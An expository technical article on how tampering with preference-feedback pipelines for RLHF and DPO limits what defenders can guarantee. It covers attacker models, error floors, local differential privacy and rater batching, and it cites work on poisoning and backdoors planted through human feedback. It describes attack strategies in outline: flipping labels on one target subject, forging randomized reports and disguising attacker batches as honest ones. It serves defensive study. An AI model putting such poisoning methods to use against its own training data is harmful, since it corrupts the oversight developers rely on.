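# How the point of tampering in a feedback pipeline changes what defenders can guarantee

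## The pipeline, the attacker and the meaning of a guarantee

Developers train AI chat models in two broad phases. In the first, a neural network learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. In the second, people compare answers the model generates, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what people preferred. The best-known method for this second phase is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many developers use a simpler related method, direct preference optimization (DPO).

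A feedback pipeline is the sequence of steps that turns people's judgements into changes in a model. Raters compare answers, vendors and developers anonymize, filter and combine the results, and training software uses them to update the model. Someone who tampers with the data at any step can change how the finished model behaves. Statisticians, cryptographers and machine-learning researchers have worked out how much harm a defender can rule out at many of these steps. The answers differ because a dishonest rater, vendor or training platform can alter different things and leave different traces.

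### The steps in order

Authors divide the pipeline differently. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists three steps. Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists four, because it treats combining several raters' judgements as a separate step. Analysing tampering requires a still finer division, since a person with access to one step often has no access to the next.

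The pipeline starts when a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning (further training on example conversations) generates two answers to each prompt. The prompts may come from the developer, users or the raters. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, point out that in a preference dataset Anthropic published in 2022, one person both chose the prompt and ranked the two answers. A malicious rater in that position controls the prompt and the ranking, but not the wording of the answers. If someone poisoned the fine-tuning conversations, the answers may already be compromised when raters compare them. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, take this possibility seriously because developers often get both fine-tuning and preference data from third parties and cannot always verify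 it.

The next step is labelling, in which a rater records which of two answers they prefer. Some interfaces collect more detail, such as a position on an eight-point scale, but developers usually reduce it to a plain choice before training. The rater may be a worker at a data vendor, a user who clicks on the better of two replies, or another AI model. Lambert puts the price of one human preference at a dollar or more, and of one from an AI model at less than a cent. The security drawback of AI labels is that an attacker who influences one judging model influences every label it produces. Even without an attacker, such models tend to favour their own answers. When humans do the labelling, the raters, groups of users acting together, or the vendor's staff could tamper with the labels, which the staff typically deliver in weekly instalments.

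Before the labels reach the developer, someone may remove the raters' identities, or software on the rater's side may flip some labels at random to protect privacy (randomized response). Whoever carries out either step is another party to trust, because they could also tamper with the data. For example, a contractor who removes names from a file can also change the labels in it.

The developer then filters the feedback. Coyne describes two common checks, agreement with "gold" labels that the designers wrote and agreement among raters. Raters who fail may lose their place in the pool. An insider who knows the gold items can leak them, and one who sets the threshold can exclude honest raters. Filtering by agreement also has a conceptual problem. It makes sense if each comparison has a right answer, but raters who represent a varied population should disagree, and a filter that treats their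 disagreement as error will delete what the developer set out to measure.

If several raters judged the same pair, the developer then combines their labels, and may keep the majority's choice or the percentage on each side. An insider could falsify either. If each pair had only one rater, each label goes into training as it is.

The last two steps are reward modelling, in which a second model learns from the labels how to score answers, and fine-tuning of the chat model. Both commonly run on software that the developer did not write. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, counted over eight million downloads of one open-source library used for these steps. In the attack they studied, the platform itself is malicious. It receives an honestly collected dataset, uses a classifier to find the pairs on a chosen subject, and swaps the preferred and rejected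 answers in some or all of them before reward modelling begins. This can corrupt the labels even if every rater and every earlier filter worked perfectly.

### From labels to scores

Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, write each record as a prompt, two answers and a label that equals 0 or 1 according to which answer the rater preferred. To turn such records into scores, developers need an assumption about how preferences arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score r, the reward, and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

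P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of zero means an even split, and a gap of 0.85 means that about 70% of raters prefer A.

A reward model is usually a language model with a small added component that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. Training adjusts it to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing, on average over the dataset,

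−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The slope of this expression measures how hard one label pulls on the gap between two scores. Suppose the reward model already scores A above B by 0.85. An honest label for A widens the gap with a force of 0.3, and a flipped label narrows it with a force of 0.7. The flipped label pulls more than twice as hard because it contradicts the current scores, while the honest label confirms them. Training settles only where the total pull to widen the gap equals the total pull to narrow it.

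In RLHF the chat model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty holds the model close to its starting point. DPO skips the separate reward model. It minimizes

−log σ(β log[π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)]),

where π is the probability that the model under training assigns to an answer, π₀ is the same probability before this training began, and β sets how strongly the method holds the model to its starting point. In effect the model's own change in probability serves as the reward.

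A corrupted label thus affects the chat model directly under DPO, whereas under RLHF it affects the reward model, which then scores answers that no rater ever saw. Rando and Tramèr stress that this limits a malicious rater, who can mislabel the answers on the screen but can't control how later answers are labeled.

### One budget, several kinds of attacker

Preference labels contain errors even without an attacker. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists hard comparisons, a shortage of experts and systematic differences between raters as ordinary causes, and distinguishes them from deliberate label flips. Theorists separate the two kinds of error by who picks the labels that go wrong and what they know when picking them.

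The corrupted fraction, α, is the share of the data that the attacker controls. That share can be counted in labels, raters or other units, so a value of α means little unless the unit is stated. In the simplest corruption model, which involves no strategy, each label flips with a fixed probability, independently of everything else. In Huber contamination, named after the statistician Peter Huber, the attacker chooses the source of part of the data. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, write this as a mixture with weight 1 − α on the honest distribution and weight α on a noise distribution that the attacker chooses. They work mainly with a more powerful opponent, the strong adversary, who inspects the whole sample and replaces up to a share α of it with arbitrary points. Zhou and colleagues adapt this model to preferences, with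 an adversary who reads the dataset and then sets up to αn of its n labels to either value.

A calculation shows how much the choice of model matters. Suppose 70% of honest raters prefer answer A to answer B, the dataset holds a large number of labels for this pair, and α is 10% of labels.

| What happens to 10% of the labels | Observed share for A | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 0.85 |
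| Each label flips with probability 10% | 66% | 0.66 |
| The attacker supplies 10% of the labels, all for B (Huber) | 63% | 0.53 |
| The attacker overwrites labels for A with labels for B (strong) | 60% | 0.41 |

Random flips do the least damage, and a defender who knows the flip rate can undo them by subtracting 10 from 66 and dividing by 0.8, which recovers the original 70%. The defender cannot correct the other two rows this way because they do not know which way the attacker pushed.

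The strong adversary gains its extra three points by removing honest labels. Seeing the individual labels in advance is a separate advantage, and researchers have argued over how much it helps. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves that an attacker who sees the sample first is no more powerful than one who commits beforehand, up to a polynomial factor in the amount of data, and the result covers attackers who can change only labels. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) likewise finds the two essentially equal when the task is to tell two distributions apart. But *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) reports sharp separations between them for testing whether a mean is zero. These results are compatible, because an attacker who sees the data may force the defender to collect much more of it without making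 a possible task impossible.

The attacker's position in the pipeline largely determines which row of the table applies. Raters whom the attacker controlled from the start, and who were given similar items to judge as the other raters, can add bad labels but cannot change anyone else's, which is close to Huber contamination. A platform that holds the finished file can overwrite any entry, so it has the strong adversary's powers.

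An attacker can also concentrate corrupted labels on one subject. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026), which studies attackers who corrupt outcomes but not inputs, distinguishes a cap on the corruption rate at every input from a cap on the average rate. Under an average cap, an attacker who can corrupt 1% of all labels can corrupt every label on a subject that makes up 1% of the data. The platform that Entezami and Naseh studied concentrates its corruption in this way. They flipped between a quarter and all of the pairs on the target subject and left the other pairs unchanged.

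### Error floors and breakdown points

The numbers 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 have a mean and a median (the middle value) of 5. An attacker now replaces the smallest entries with 1,000, one at a time.

| Entries replaced | Corrupted fraction | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 20% | 204.6 | 6 |
| 2 and 4 | 40% | 403.8 | 8 |
| 2, 4 and 5 | 60% | 602.8 | 1,000 |

A single false entry can shift the mean of a list of any length arbitrarily far if its value is large enough. The median moves only a little and stays within the range of the honest numbers as long as the attacker controls less than half the list. A method's breakdown point is the fraction of corrupted entries at which it can no longer guarantee any useful accuracy. This fraction is one half for the median and effectively zero for the mean.

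Below the breakdown point some error still remains. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, gives the standard result for n draws from a bell curve with a spread of 1, when a strong adversary has replaced a share α of them and α is below one third. With probability at least 95%, the median lands within a constant multiple of

1/√n + α

of the true mean. A hundred times as much data cuts the first term to a tenth and leaves the second where it was. That second term is the error floor, the part of the error that tampering causes and that no amount of data removes.

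Diakonikolas and Kane explain why no method can escape this limit. If two possible truths are close enough together, an attacker can add noise to each so that the resulting data look exactly alike, and the defender cannot tell which is real even with an infinite sample. The same is true of the pair of answers in the earlier calculation. Suppose the defender sees 60% of labels for A and knows that a strong adversary may have overwritten up to 10% of all labels. The honest share could be anything from 50% to 70%. The best estimate is 60%, which may be wrong by ten points, and more labels from the same source will not narrow the range.

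Unlike the five numbers, a preference label can only be 0 or 1, so nobody can submit a wildly distant value. Averaging labels is therefore safer than averaging unbounded numbers, but it still has a breakdown point. At α = 50%, an observed even split is consistent with any honest share from 0% to 100%. Breakdown occurs at a lower α if the defender needs only the direction of the preference, because a 70% majority is safe only while α stays below 20%.

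The floor depends on what the defender can assume about the data. For bell-curve data, it is proportional to α. If the defender knows only that the variance is bounded, it is proportional to √α, which is ten times higher when 1% of the data is corrupted, constants aside. The floor also depends on the available computing power. Reward models have many parameters, and taking the median of each coordinate separately can produce a floor that grows with the square root of the number of parameters. Kamath recounts that until 2016, every known method for the many-dimensional problem either had a floor of that kind or had a running time that grew exponentially with the dimension. Algorithms published that year avoided both problems for bell-curve data.

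### What a guarantee covers

A guarantee, in the sense used from here on, is a bound on error that holds against every attacker with a stated position, budget and knowledge. Most of the theorems in this field share one shape: for every such attacker, with high probability,

error ≤ (a term that shrinks as data grows) + (an error floor that depends on α).

A guarantee holds for every attack it covers, while an experiment tests only particular attacks. An experiment that plants bad labels and measures the resulting harm shows that at least that much harm is possible. If the attack fails, a better one might still succeed.

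A guarantee must also specify which error it bounds. This could be the error in the share of people who prefer A, in the reward model's parameters, or in the tuned model's behaviour. Zhou and colleagues bound the error in behaviour, which they measure as the average true reward of a comparison model minus that of the tuned model. Turning a bound on the labels into a bound on behaviour requires a further argument about training.

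*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* observes that a strong adversary can imitate any attacker who only adds data or only deletes it. A bound against the strong adversary therefore also holds against these weaker attackers at the same α, but a bound against them need not hold against the strong adversary. The broader guarantee has a higher error floor, which the defender accepts needlessly if the only realistic attackers are raters.

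### Three questions for every step

At a given point in the pipeline, the attacker may be able to corrupt a single label, all the labels from one rater, or every pair on one subject. This makes percentages from different studies hard to compare. For example, when Sanderson and colleagues poison 2% of the supervised fine-tuning data, they mean 2% of the 4,500 examples that teach the model to refuse harmful requests. That is 90 examples, or less than 0.4% of the full training set of 24,500.

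Later steps in the pipeline can shrink or enlarge the attacker's change. A vote among several raters can erase one bad label. But a filter that removes honest raters raises the attacker's share of the remaining feedback, and a reward model trained on a few thousand labels applies what it learned to every answer it scores.

Defenders can detect tampering only if they still have the information that reveals it, so a check that works early in the pipeline may be impossible later. Fifty labels that all lean the same way look suspicious when they are listed under one rater's name, but are easy to miss once the names are removed and the labels are mixed with others. Privacy measures such as secure aggregation, which shows a server only the sum of many contributions, deliberately withhold such details.

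### A running example

Suppose a developer hires 1,000 raters and each supplies a batch of 100 labels, for 100,000 labels in all. An attacker controls 50 of the raters, so the corrupted fraction is 5% of both raters and labels. The 5,000 corrupted labels make up 50 batches that the attacker controls completely, and the other 950 batches are honest.

A dishonest training platform with the same budget of 5,000 labels could change five labels in each of the 1,000 batches, or every label on a subject that makes up a twentieth of the data. Both attacks change the same number of labels.

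The set-up does not specify whether the labels still carry the raters' names when the developer checks them, whether several raters judge the same pair, whether random flips for privacy come before or after the tampering, or whether the labels feed a reward model or tune the chat model directly. Each of these details affects what the developer can guarantee against the 50 raters, the platform, or both.

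## Randomizing labels before or after the attacker acts

Preference labels can reveal personal information. In an experiment on financial advice by Zhou and colleagues, for example, each comparison set a high-risk answer against a low-risk one, so a person's labels would show their attitude to risk. A developer can avoid learning any one rater's answer by having each rater's device flip some labels at random before sending them. The flips make the results less accurate even if everyone is honest. They also give an attacker more influence, but only if the attacker acts after the flips.

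### Randomized response

The usual flipping method, randomized response, dates from a 1965 paper by Warner on surveys in which people might answer evasively. The device reports the true label with probability q = e^ε / (e^ε + 1) and the opposite label otherwise, where ε is the privacy parameter the developer chooses. The device reports the true label 73% of the time at ε = 1 and 52.5% of the time at ε = 0.1.

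Randomized response satisfies local differential privacy. A randomizing procedure meets this condition at level ε if, for any two inputs, the probability of any given output under one input is at most e^ε times its probability under the other. With ε = 1, someone who sees the report "A" can raise their odds that the rater prefers A by a factor of at most about 2.7. This guarantee covers one label, so a rater who supplies a hundred needs a stronger one. "Local" means that the noise is added before the data leaves the rater, so the protection holds even if the developer is dishonest. *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) cites Google's RAPPOR system and Apple's iOS as large deployments.

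The developer can correct for the flips on average. If p is the share of raters who prefer A, the expected share of reports that read "A" is

s = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = ½ + (2q − 1)(p − ½).

The noise shrinks the distance from an even split by a factor of 2q − 1, so the developer stretches it back:

estimate = ½ + c(ε)(s − ½), where c(ε) = 1 / (2q − 1) = (e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1).

This estimate is unbiased, meaning it averages out to p over many repetitions. The same correction undid the random 10% flips in the previous section, where dividing by 0.8 was equivalent to setting c = 1.25.

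Stretching the signal also increases the sampling error. With 1,000 raters and one label each, s has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The estimate has a standard error of 3.4 points at ε = 1 and 32 points at ε = 0.1. More raters would reduce these errors.

### False inputs and forged messages

A dishonest rater can tamper with a label before or after the point where it should be randomized. In the first case, the rater chooses A while preferring B, and the unaltered software randomizes that answer like any other. Papers call this order CTL, for "corruption-then-LDP" (local differential privacy). In the second, the rater alters the software, or the message it sends, so that "A" always arrives. Papers call this order LTC, for "LDP-then-corruption". A contractor or training platform that edits labels after they leave the devices always works in the LTC order. The 50 dishonest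 raters in the running example could work in either order, depending on whether they can interfere with the labelling software.

The correction makes a forged message count c(ε) times as much, on average, as a false input. In the developer's average, a received "A" counts as ½ + c(ε)/2 and a received "B" as ½ − c(ε)/2, or 1.58 and −0.58 at ε = 1. Changing one received message from B to A therefore moves the total by c(ε). Changing one input from B to A moves it by 1 on average, because the device turns many of the false A's back into B's.

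Suppose each rater gives one label, 60% of honest raters prefer A, and the attacker controls 5% of raters, who always report "A". If these raters enter "A" into honest software that then randomizes it, the estimate tends to 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.62, a shift of 0.02 at any ε. If they instead forge the randomized messages at ε = 1, each message counts as 1.58, compared with an average of 0.6 for an honest rater, and the estimate rises by about 0.049. At ε = 0.1, each forged message counts as 10.5, and the estimate rises by about 0.495, to 1.095, which is above the maximum possible share of 1.

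| ε | Device reports the truth | c(ε) | Estimate with 5% false inputs | Estimate with 5% forged messages | Breakdown point for forging raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 100% | 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 50% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 1.10 | 0.62 | 0.623 | 47.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.16 | 0.62 | 0.649 | 31.6% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 4.08 | 0.62 | 0.697 | 19.7% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 20.0 | 0.62 | 1.095 | 4.8% |

An estimate above 100% can occur without an attack. With 1,000 raters at ε = 0.1, random error alone would push an honest estimate of a 60% majority past 100% about one time in ten. With far more raters, such an estimate would be suspicious, but a careful attacker would forge fewer labels to avoid it. Forging the labels of about 4% of raters is enough to make a 60% majority look unanimous.

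The last column comes from comparing two extreme populations. If every honest rater prefers B, a share 1 − q of their reports still reads "A", and forgers who all send "A" raise the overall share to (1 − α)(1 − q) + α. If every honest rater prefers A, forgers who all send "B" can lower it to (1 − α)q. The two shares are equal when forgers make up α = (1 − e^(−ε))/2 of raters, and at or above that point the developer can't tell unanimous support for A from unanimous support for B. The attacker in the example, with 5% of raters, is past that point at ε = 0.1. An insider who overwrites the finished file needs a smaller share, α = 1/(2c(ε)) of the labels, because they also remove honest reports. This share is 23% at ε = 1 and 2.5% at ε = 0.1. Against false inputs, the breakdown point stays at 50% at any noise level, given enough data.

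### Why a better protocol does not help

Cheu and colleagues prove that no non-interactive protocol can avoid the problem by using a different kind of noise or a more robust way of combining the reports. In a non-interactive protocol, each rater sends a single message without seeing anyone else's.

The proof first reduces every such protocol for binary choices to randomized response. Earlier work had shown that any ε-private procedure on a binary input behaves exactly like randomized response followed by further processing. An attacker can therefore choose a forged bit, apply the same processing to it and send the result.

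The attack itself is simple. The attacker picks m of the n raters at random and has each report "A". Cheu and colleagues show that when honest raters are evenly split, the resulting messages are hard to tell apart from those of an honest population that leans towards A. On a scale from −1 (all prefer B) to 1 (all prefer A), that population's lean is c(ε)(m/n + √(2 ln 6 / n)). Any estimate must be badly off in at least one of the two cases. With at least 931 raters, of whom the attacker controls at most an eighth, the error in one of them is at least

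c(ε) · (m/(2n) + √(ln 6 / (2n)))

with probability at least 1/78. That probability is low, so the theorem does not predict a typical error, but it does rule out any guarantee that promises less error with higher confidence. For 5% of raters at ε = 1, the part of the bound that remains with unlimited data is 2.7 percentage points on the usual 0-to-100% scale. Forgers can shift the ordinary randomized-response estimate by 5.4 points when opinion is evenly split, so no other protocol could do better by more than a factor of two or so.

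Forged messages do more damage when a question has more possible answers. Suppose each person reports one of d options and the developer wants the frequency of every option. A fraction α of people can skew the distribution by about α if they lie about their inputs, but by about α√d/ε if they forge messages, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The breakdown point falls to roughly ε/√d, which is on the order of 1% of people for a vocabulary of 10,000 words at ε = 1. A preference label has only two values, so the √d factor hardly matters for plain comparisons, but it would matter to a developer who asks raters to choose among many categories.

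The choice of protocol still matters when there are many options. One simple scheme applies randomized response separately to each of the d options and sends d bits. Forgers can then cause an error of about αd/ε, which is √d times larger than necessary. The protocols that Cheu and colleagues found most resistant generally compress each person's report to a single bit, which limits the information any one message can carry.

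These attackers choose their messages without seeing anyone else's. *Robust Testing and Estimation under Manipulation Attacks* (Acharya, Sun and Zhang, 2021) studies an attacker who reads every message before deciding which to replace. The error floor for estimating a distribution over d options is still of order α√d/ε, compared with α when there is no noise, so the extra knowledge helps the attacker by at most a logarithmic factor. The paper also finds that limiting message length can amplify manipulation, as privacy noise does. If each person may send only ℓ bits, too few to name their option, the floor rises to about α√(d/2^ℓ). In both cases each message carries little information about the person's data, and the server has to magnify it.

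### Matching bounds for the two orders

The results so far show that randomizing labels before the attacker acts is dangerous. Showing that the order itself makes the difference also requires a guarantee for randomizing after the attack that no protocol that randomizes first could match. *On robustness and local differential privacy* (Li, Berrett and Yu, 2022) took a step towards this with a general lower bound on error in which the effects of Huber contamination and privacy appear separately.

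Zhou and Zhang, in *Locally Private and Robust Multi-Armed Bandits*, then settled the question for estimating a mean. For bounded data, which includes preference labels, and ε of at most 1, the smallest error that any method can guarantee with high probability is, up to constants,

- corruption first: α + 1/(ε√n)
- privacy first: α/ε + 1/(ε√n).

An algorithm achieves these rates, and a proof shows that no algorithm can do better. The sampling term is the same in both orders, but the error floor differs by a factor of 1/ε, which is about c(ε)/2 for small ε.

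The explanation is that an attacker who corrupts a fraction α of a dataset can hide a difference of about α in it. Randomization shrinks every difference by a factor of order ε, so an attacker who corrupts the noisy messages can hide a difference of about α/ε between the populations behind them. An attacker who corrupts the raw answers can hide a difference of only about α. If corruption occurs both before and after randomization, the privacy-first rate applies.

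### From shares to tuned models

A developer who tunes a chat model needs to know more than the share of people who prefer one answer. Zhou and colleagues extend the analysis to RLHF and DPO by reducing both to logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features. For RLHF, they assume that an answer's reward is such a sum, with known features and unknown weights. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers one answer then depends only on the weighted difference between the two answers' features. For DPO, they make a similar assumption about the model's probabilities, and the labels again follow a logistic regression. In both cases, the task is to estimate the weights from private and corrupted preferences.

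Their training loss replaces each received label with its corrected value, 1.58 or −0.58 at ε = 1. In the earlier example of an answer that 70% of raters prefer, the pulls of 0.3 and 0.7 on the score gap become 0.88 and 1.28. Flipping one label from A to B changes the pull by 2.16 instead of 1, the same factor c(ε) as before.

The algorithm needs ε as an input but not the order in which noise and tampering occurred, although its guarantee depends on that order. Up to constants, the floor on the tuned model's shortfall in reward is √α if tampering comes first and c(ε)√α if noise comes first. Under the extra assumption of uniform coverage, which requires the compared answers to differ in every direction the features allow, the floors fall to α and c(ε)α. These bounds hold against the strong adversary.

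The RLHF version scores each candidate model by the least favourable reward weights consistent with the data, so the data only has to cover the behaviour of the model the developer wants to match. DPO does not use this worst-case scoring, and its bound depends on how well the data covers every model in the class, which is usually a much stricter condition.

*Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption of linear rewards. It changes one line of an existing variant of DPO, replacing the logarithmic loss with the squared difference between predicted probability and label. A single wrong label can make the logarithmic loss arbitrarily large but can add only a limited amount to the squared loss. The resulting floors under Huber contamination are √α and √(c(ε)α). *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2026) analyses the same algorithm more carefully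 and lowers the floors to α and c(ε)α. It also proves floors of the same order for online training, in which raters compare answers from the model as it improves.

| Analysis | Attacker | Floor, corruption first | Floor, privacy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, linear rewards | Strong adversary | √α | c(ε)√α |
| The same, with uniform coverage | Strong adversary | α | c(ε)α |
| *Square χPO*, general models | Huber | √α | √(c(ε)α) |
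| Weng and colleagues, general models, offline and online | Huber | α | c(ε)α |

With α at 5% of labels and ε = 1, the floors in the last row are 0.05 and 0.108, compared with 0.22 and 0.33 in the row above. These bounds are more useful for comparing the two orders than for predicting the actual loss, because every row leaves out a multiplier that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. In the linear analysis, part of that multiplier is 2 + e^B + e^(−B), where B caps the size of the weights. This part is about 5 for B = 1 and 150 for B = 5.

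### Huber contamination and concentrated attacks

The low floors in the last row depend on the Huber assumption, under which the attacker cannot use the whole budget on one subject. That assumption doesn't hold for a dishonest platform, which can target a single subject with its whole budget.

Suppose a platform may overwrite a fraction α = 5% of all labels and there is no privacy noise. If it spreads the changes evenly, it shifts the observed preference by at most five percentage points on every subject, and the root-mean-square error across the data is 0.05. If it instead overwrites every label on a subject that makes up 5% of the data, the error can be as high as 1 on that subject and 0 elsewhere, which gives a root-mean-square error of √α, or 0.22. With privacy noise at ε = 1, the platform can reverse a unanimous preference on a subject by changing only 46% of its noisy labels. The same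 budget then covers 10.8% of the data, and the root-mean-square error rises to √(c(ε)α), or 0.33.

This calculation assumes a model flexible enough to learn each subject separately. It suggests that when the attacker can concentrate the attack, the square roots in the older bounds are not just a weakness of the proofs. It also fits a guess by Zhou and colleagues that, without uniform coverage, the true gap between the two orders is √c(ε) rather than the c(ε) in their bound.

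Mean estimation is the only one of these problems with a complete answer, and that answer assumes Huber contamination. For alignment, Weng and colleagues use lower bounds that Zhou and Zhang proved for bandit problems, where a learner picks among options and sees a numerical reward for each choice. These bounds also apply to alignment because learning from comparisons can't be easier than learning from the rewards themselves. They match the new floors in their dependence on α and ε, but not in the large multiplier. For the strong adversary, Zhou and colleagues prove only upper bounds and conjecture that the factor c(ε) is unavoidable under uniform coverage. Weng and colleagues list stronger adaptive attackers as an open problem for general models, although their online result allows an attacker who adapts to earlier rounds. A developer can therefore rely on the 2026 floors against a fixed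 group of raters who see the same mix of items as everyone else, but not against a platform that reads the file and picks its targets.

### A small experiment

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the order matters for a neural network. They had GPT-4o write 1,697 comparisons about financial decisions, with the low-risk answer always marked as preferred, and corrupted 10% of the labels. They then tuned GPT2-large, a small model from 2019, with a version of DPO that corrects for the flips. Another language model judged how often the tuned model's answers beat those from before preference tuning.

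| ε | Win rate, corruption first | Win rate, privacy first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.6% ± 5.1 | 65.4% ± 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 64.4% ± 2.8 | 58.6% ± 2.6 |

The gap widens as ε falls, as the theory predicts. With five runs per setting, the gap is smaller than the spread between runs at ε = 1 and about twice the spread at ε = 0.5.

The simulated attacker was also weak. It chose labels at random and made them wrong. When corruption came first, the privacy noise flipped some of these labels back. At ε = 0.5, that left about 40% of all labels wrong, compared with 44% when privacy came first. After correction, the estimated share of raters who prefer the cautious answer would be 90% with corruption first and 75% with privacy first, when the true share is 100%. An attacker who concentrated on particular prompts might do more harm. The experiments by Weng and colleagues do not test this, since they compare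 loss functions under privacy noise alone.

### Remedies and the trust they require

Cheu and colleagues recommend that anyone worried about manipulation enforce correct randomization, for example through software attestation, in which hardware in the rater's device certifies that the approved program produced the message. A dishonest rater can still give the program a false label but can no longer choose its output, so the attack changes from privacy first to corruption first. In the example with 5% of raters and ε = 0.1, the shift drops from 0.495 to 0.02. The program must also run only once per comparison, or the rater could repeat it until it produced the desired label. Cryptographic protocols can also force raters to draw their messages from the correct distribution.

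Attestation requires trusting the hardware's maker and the approved program. It protects a label only until the last check of the device's signature. If the developer checks signatures on arrival and then passes a file without the signatures to a training platform, the platform can forge labels as before, and every label it changes still counts c(ε) times.

Another option is to collect the raw labels and add the randomness during training. This is central differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the odds of each possible trained model. The *Square χPO* paper analyses a version that picks the final model at random, with higher probability for models that fit the labels better. All label corruption now happens before the privacy step, so the error it causes does not grow with the noise, and the floor is √α at every ε. The sampling error is also lower, because a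 factor of 1 + 1/√ε replaces c(ε). At ε = 0.1, that factor is about 4 instead of 20. This version also protects the prompts and answers, which randomized response on labels leaves exposed.

The drawback is that raters must trust the developer with their true answers, which local privacy is meant to avoid. The guarantee also assumes that whoever runs the training makes the random choice honestly. The algorithm is not yet practical, because nobody knows how to sample efficiently from such a large set of possible models. The paper presents it as a theoretical benchmark.

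Shuffling lies between local and central privacy. Each device adds a little noise, and an intermediary mixes the messages from many raters before the developer sees them. Mixing helps hide each person, so the devices can use a larger ε for the same overall protection. If a developer could raise ε on each device from 0.1 to 3, a forged message would count 1.1 times as much as a false input instead of 20 times. Cheu and colleagues expect shuffling to be much more resistant to manipulation, and they expect the same of multiparty computation, the family of cryptographic methods that includes secure aggregation.

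The raters must trust the shuffler not to tell the developer who sent each message, and the developer must trust it to pass the messages on unchanged. Dishonest raters can weaken the privacy protection by leaving out their noise, so that fewer raters' noise hides each label than it appears. After the shuffle, the developer can no longer see which labels came from the same person.

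## Removing or keeping the link between a rater's labels

Deleting the rater ID column from a file has much the same effect as shuffling. A defender who could have looked for 50 suspicious raters must then look for 5,000 suspicious labels.

### Names, pseudonyms and unlinked labels

In the running example, the developer's file has 100,000 rows, each with one label and the rater's name. The developer can replace each name with a random code, called a pseudonym, and use the same code for all 100 of that rater's labels. Someone who sees only the file can't tell who rater 417 is, but can see that rater 417's labels form a batch. If the developer deletes the codes or gives every row a different one, the labels become unlinkable, meaning that the file no longer shows which of them came from the same rater.

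On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, and their votes produce a public ranking. The site has released its votes in a pseudonymous file, with a scrambled identifier for each voter. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) analysed this file.

Pseudonyms protect privacy less than unlinking does, because anyone who can identify the author of one label can link that person to their other 99. The codes help the defender only if whoever assigns them is honest. A dishonest contractor could scatter the 5,000 bad labels over all 1,000 codes, five to each, and leave no bad batches to find.

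### What pooling costs

Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, measured how much it helps to keep each source's data together as a batch. In the simplest version of their problem, every honest source supplies a batch of m draws from the same distribution. The attacker controls a fraction α of the sources and can submit any data from them after reading all the honest batches. If the defender pools the data, no method can guarantee an error below order α. If the defender keeps the batches, this floor falls to order α/√m, which Qiao and Valiant prove no method can beat, even with infinitely many sources. For example, if the attacker controls 5% of raters and m = 100, the floor falls from order 0.05 to order 0.005, ignoring constants and logarithms.

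An example adapted from *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) shows where the pooled floor comes from. Suppose every comparison sets a cautious answer against a bold one, and the pooled file holds 95,000 labels for the cautious answer and 5,000 for the bold one. All the raters may be honest and choose the bold answer 5% of the time, or honest raters may never choose it while 50 attackers always do. The pooled file looks the same in both cases. If pseudonyms link each rater's labels, honest disagreement appears as about five bold choices from most raters, while the attack appears as 50 raters who chose only the bold answer.

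A more careful attacker would imitate honest raters. Suppose honest raters choose the cautious answer 60% of the time, so a typical honest batch of 100 labels has about 60 cautious choices, with a standard deviation of 4.9. If the 50 attackers choose the cautious answer every time, they raise the pooled share to 62%, but their batches lie eight standard deviations from the rest, and the median batch still has about 60. To blend in, they might submit 70 cautious choices each, since about 24 of the 950 honest raters would have at least that many by chance. This raises the average by only half a percentage point, because the attackers are 5% of raters and each is ten points above the honest average. Chance variation in a batch's share shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of labels in the batch, so the amount attackers can shift the average without standing out shrinks at the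 same rate.

Even 50 false batches that each total exactly 70 would form a visible spike, since only about ten honest raters would have that total. The best attack therefore shapes the whole set of false batches so that one honest population looks exactly like another. Batches make this harder because small differences become easier to see over many labels. If the honest share is 60% in one population and 61% in another, an attacker can disguise one as the other by controlling about 1% of single labels, but needs about 8% of the batches when each contains 100 labels.

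The same calculation gives the largest difference between two honest shares near 60% that attackers controlling 5% of raters can hide. Hiring more raters does not reduce this difference if attackers still control 5% of them.

| Labels per rater | Widest gap the attackers can disguise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 points |
| 10 | 2.1 points |
| 100 | 0.64 points |
| 1,000 | 0.20 points |

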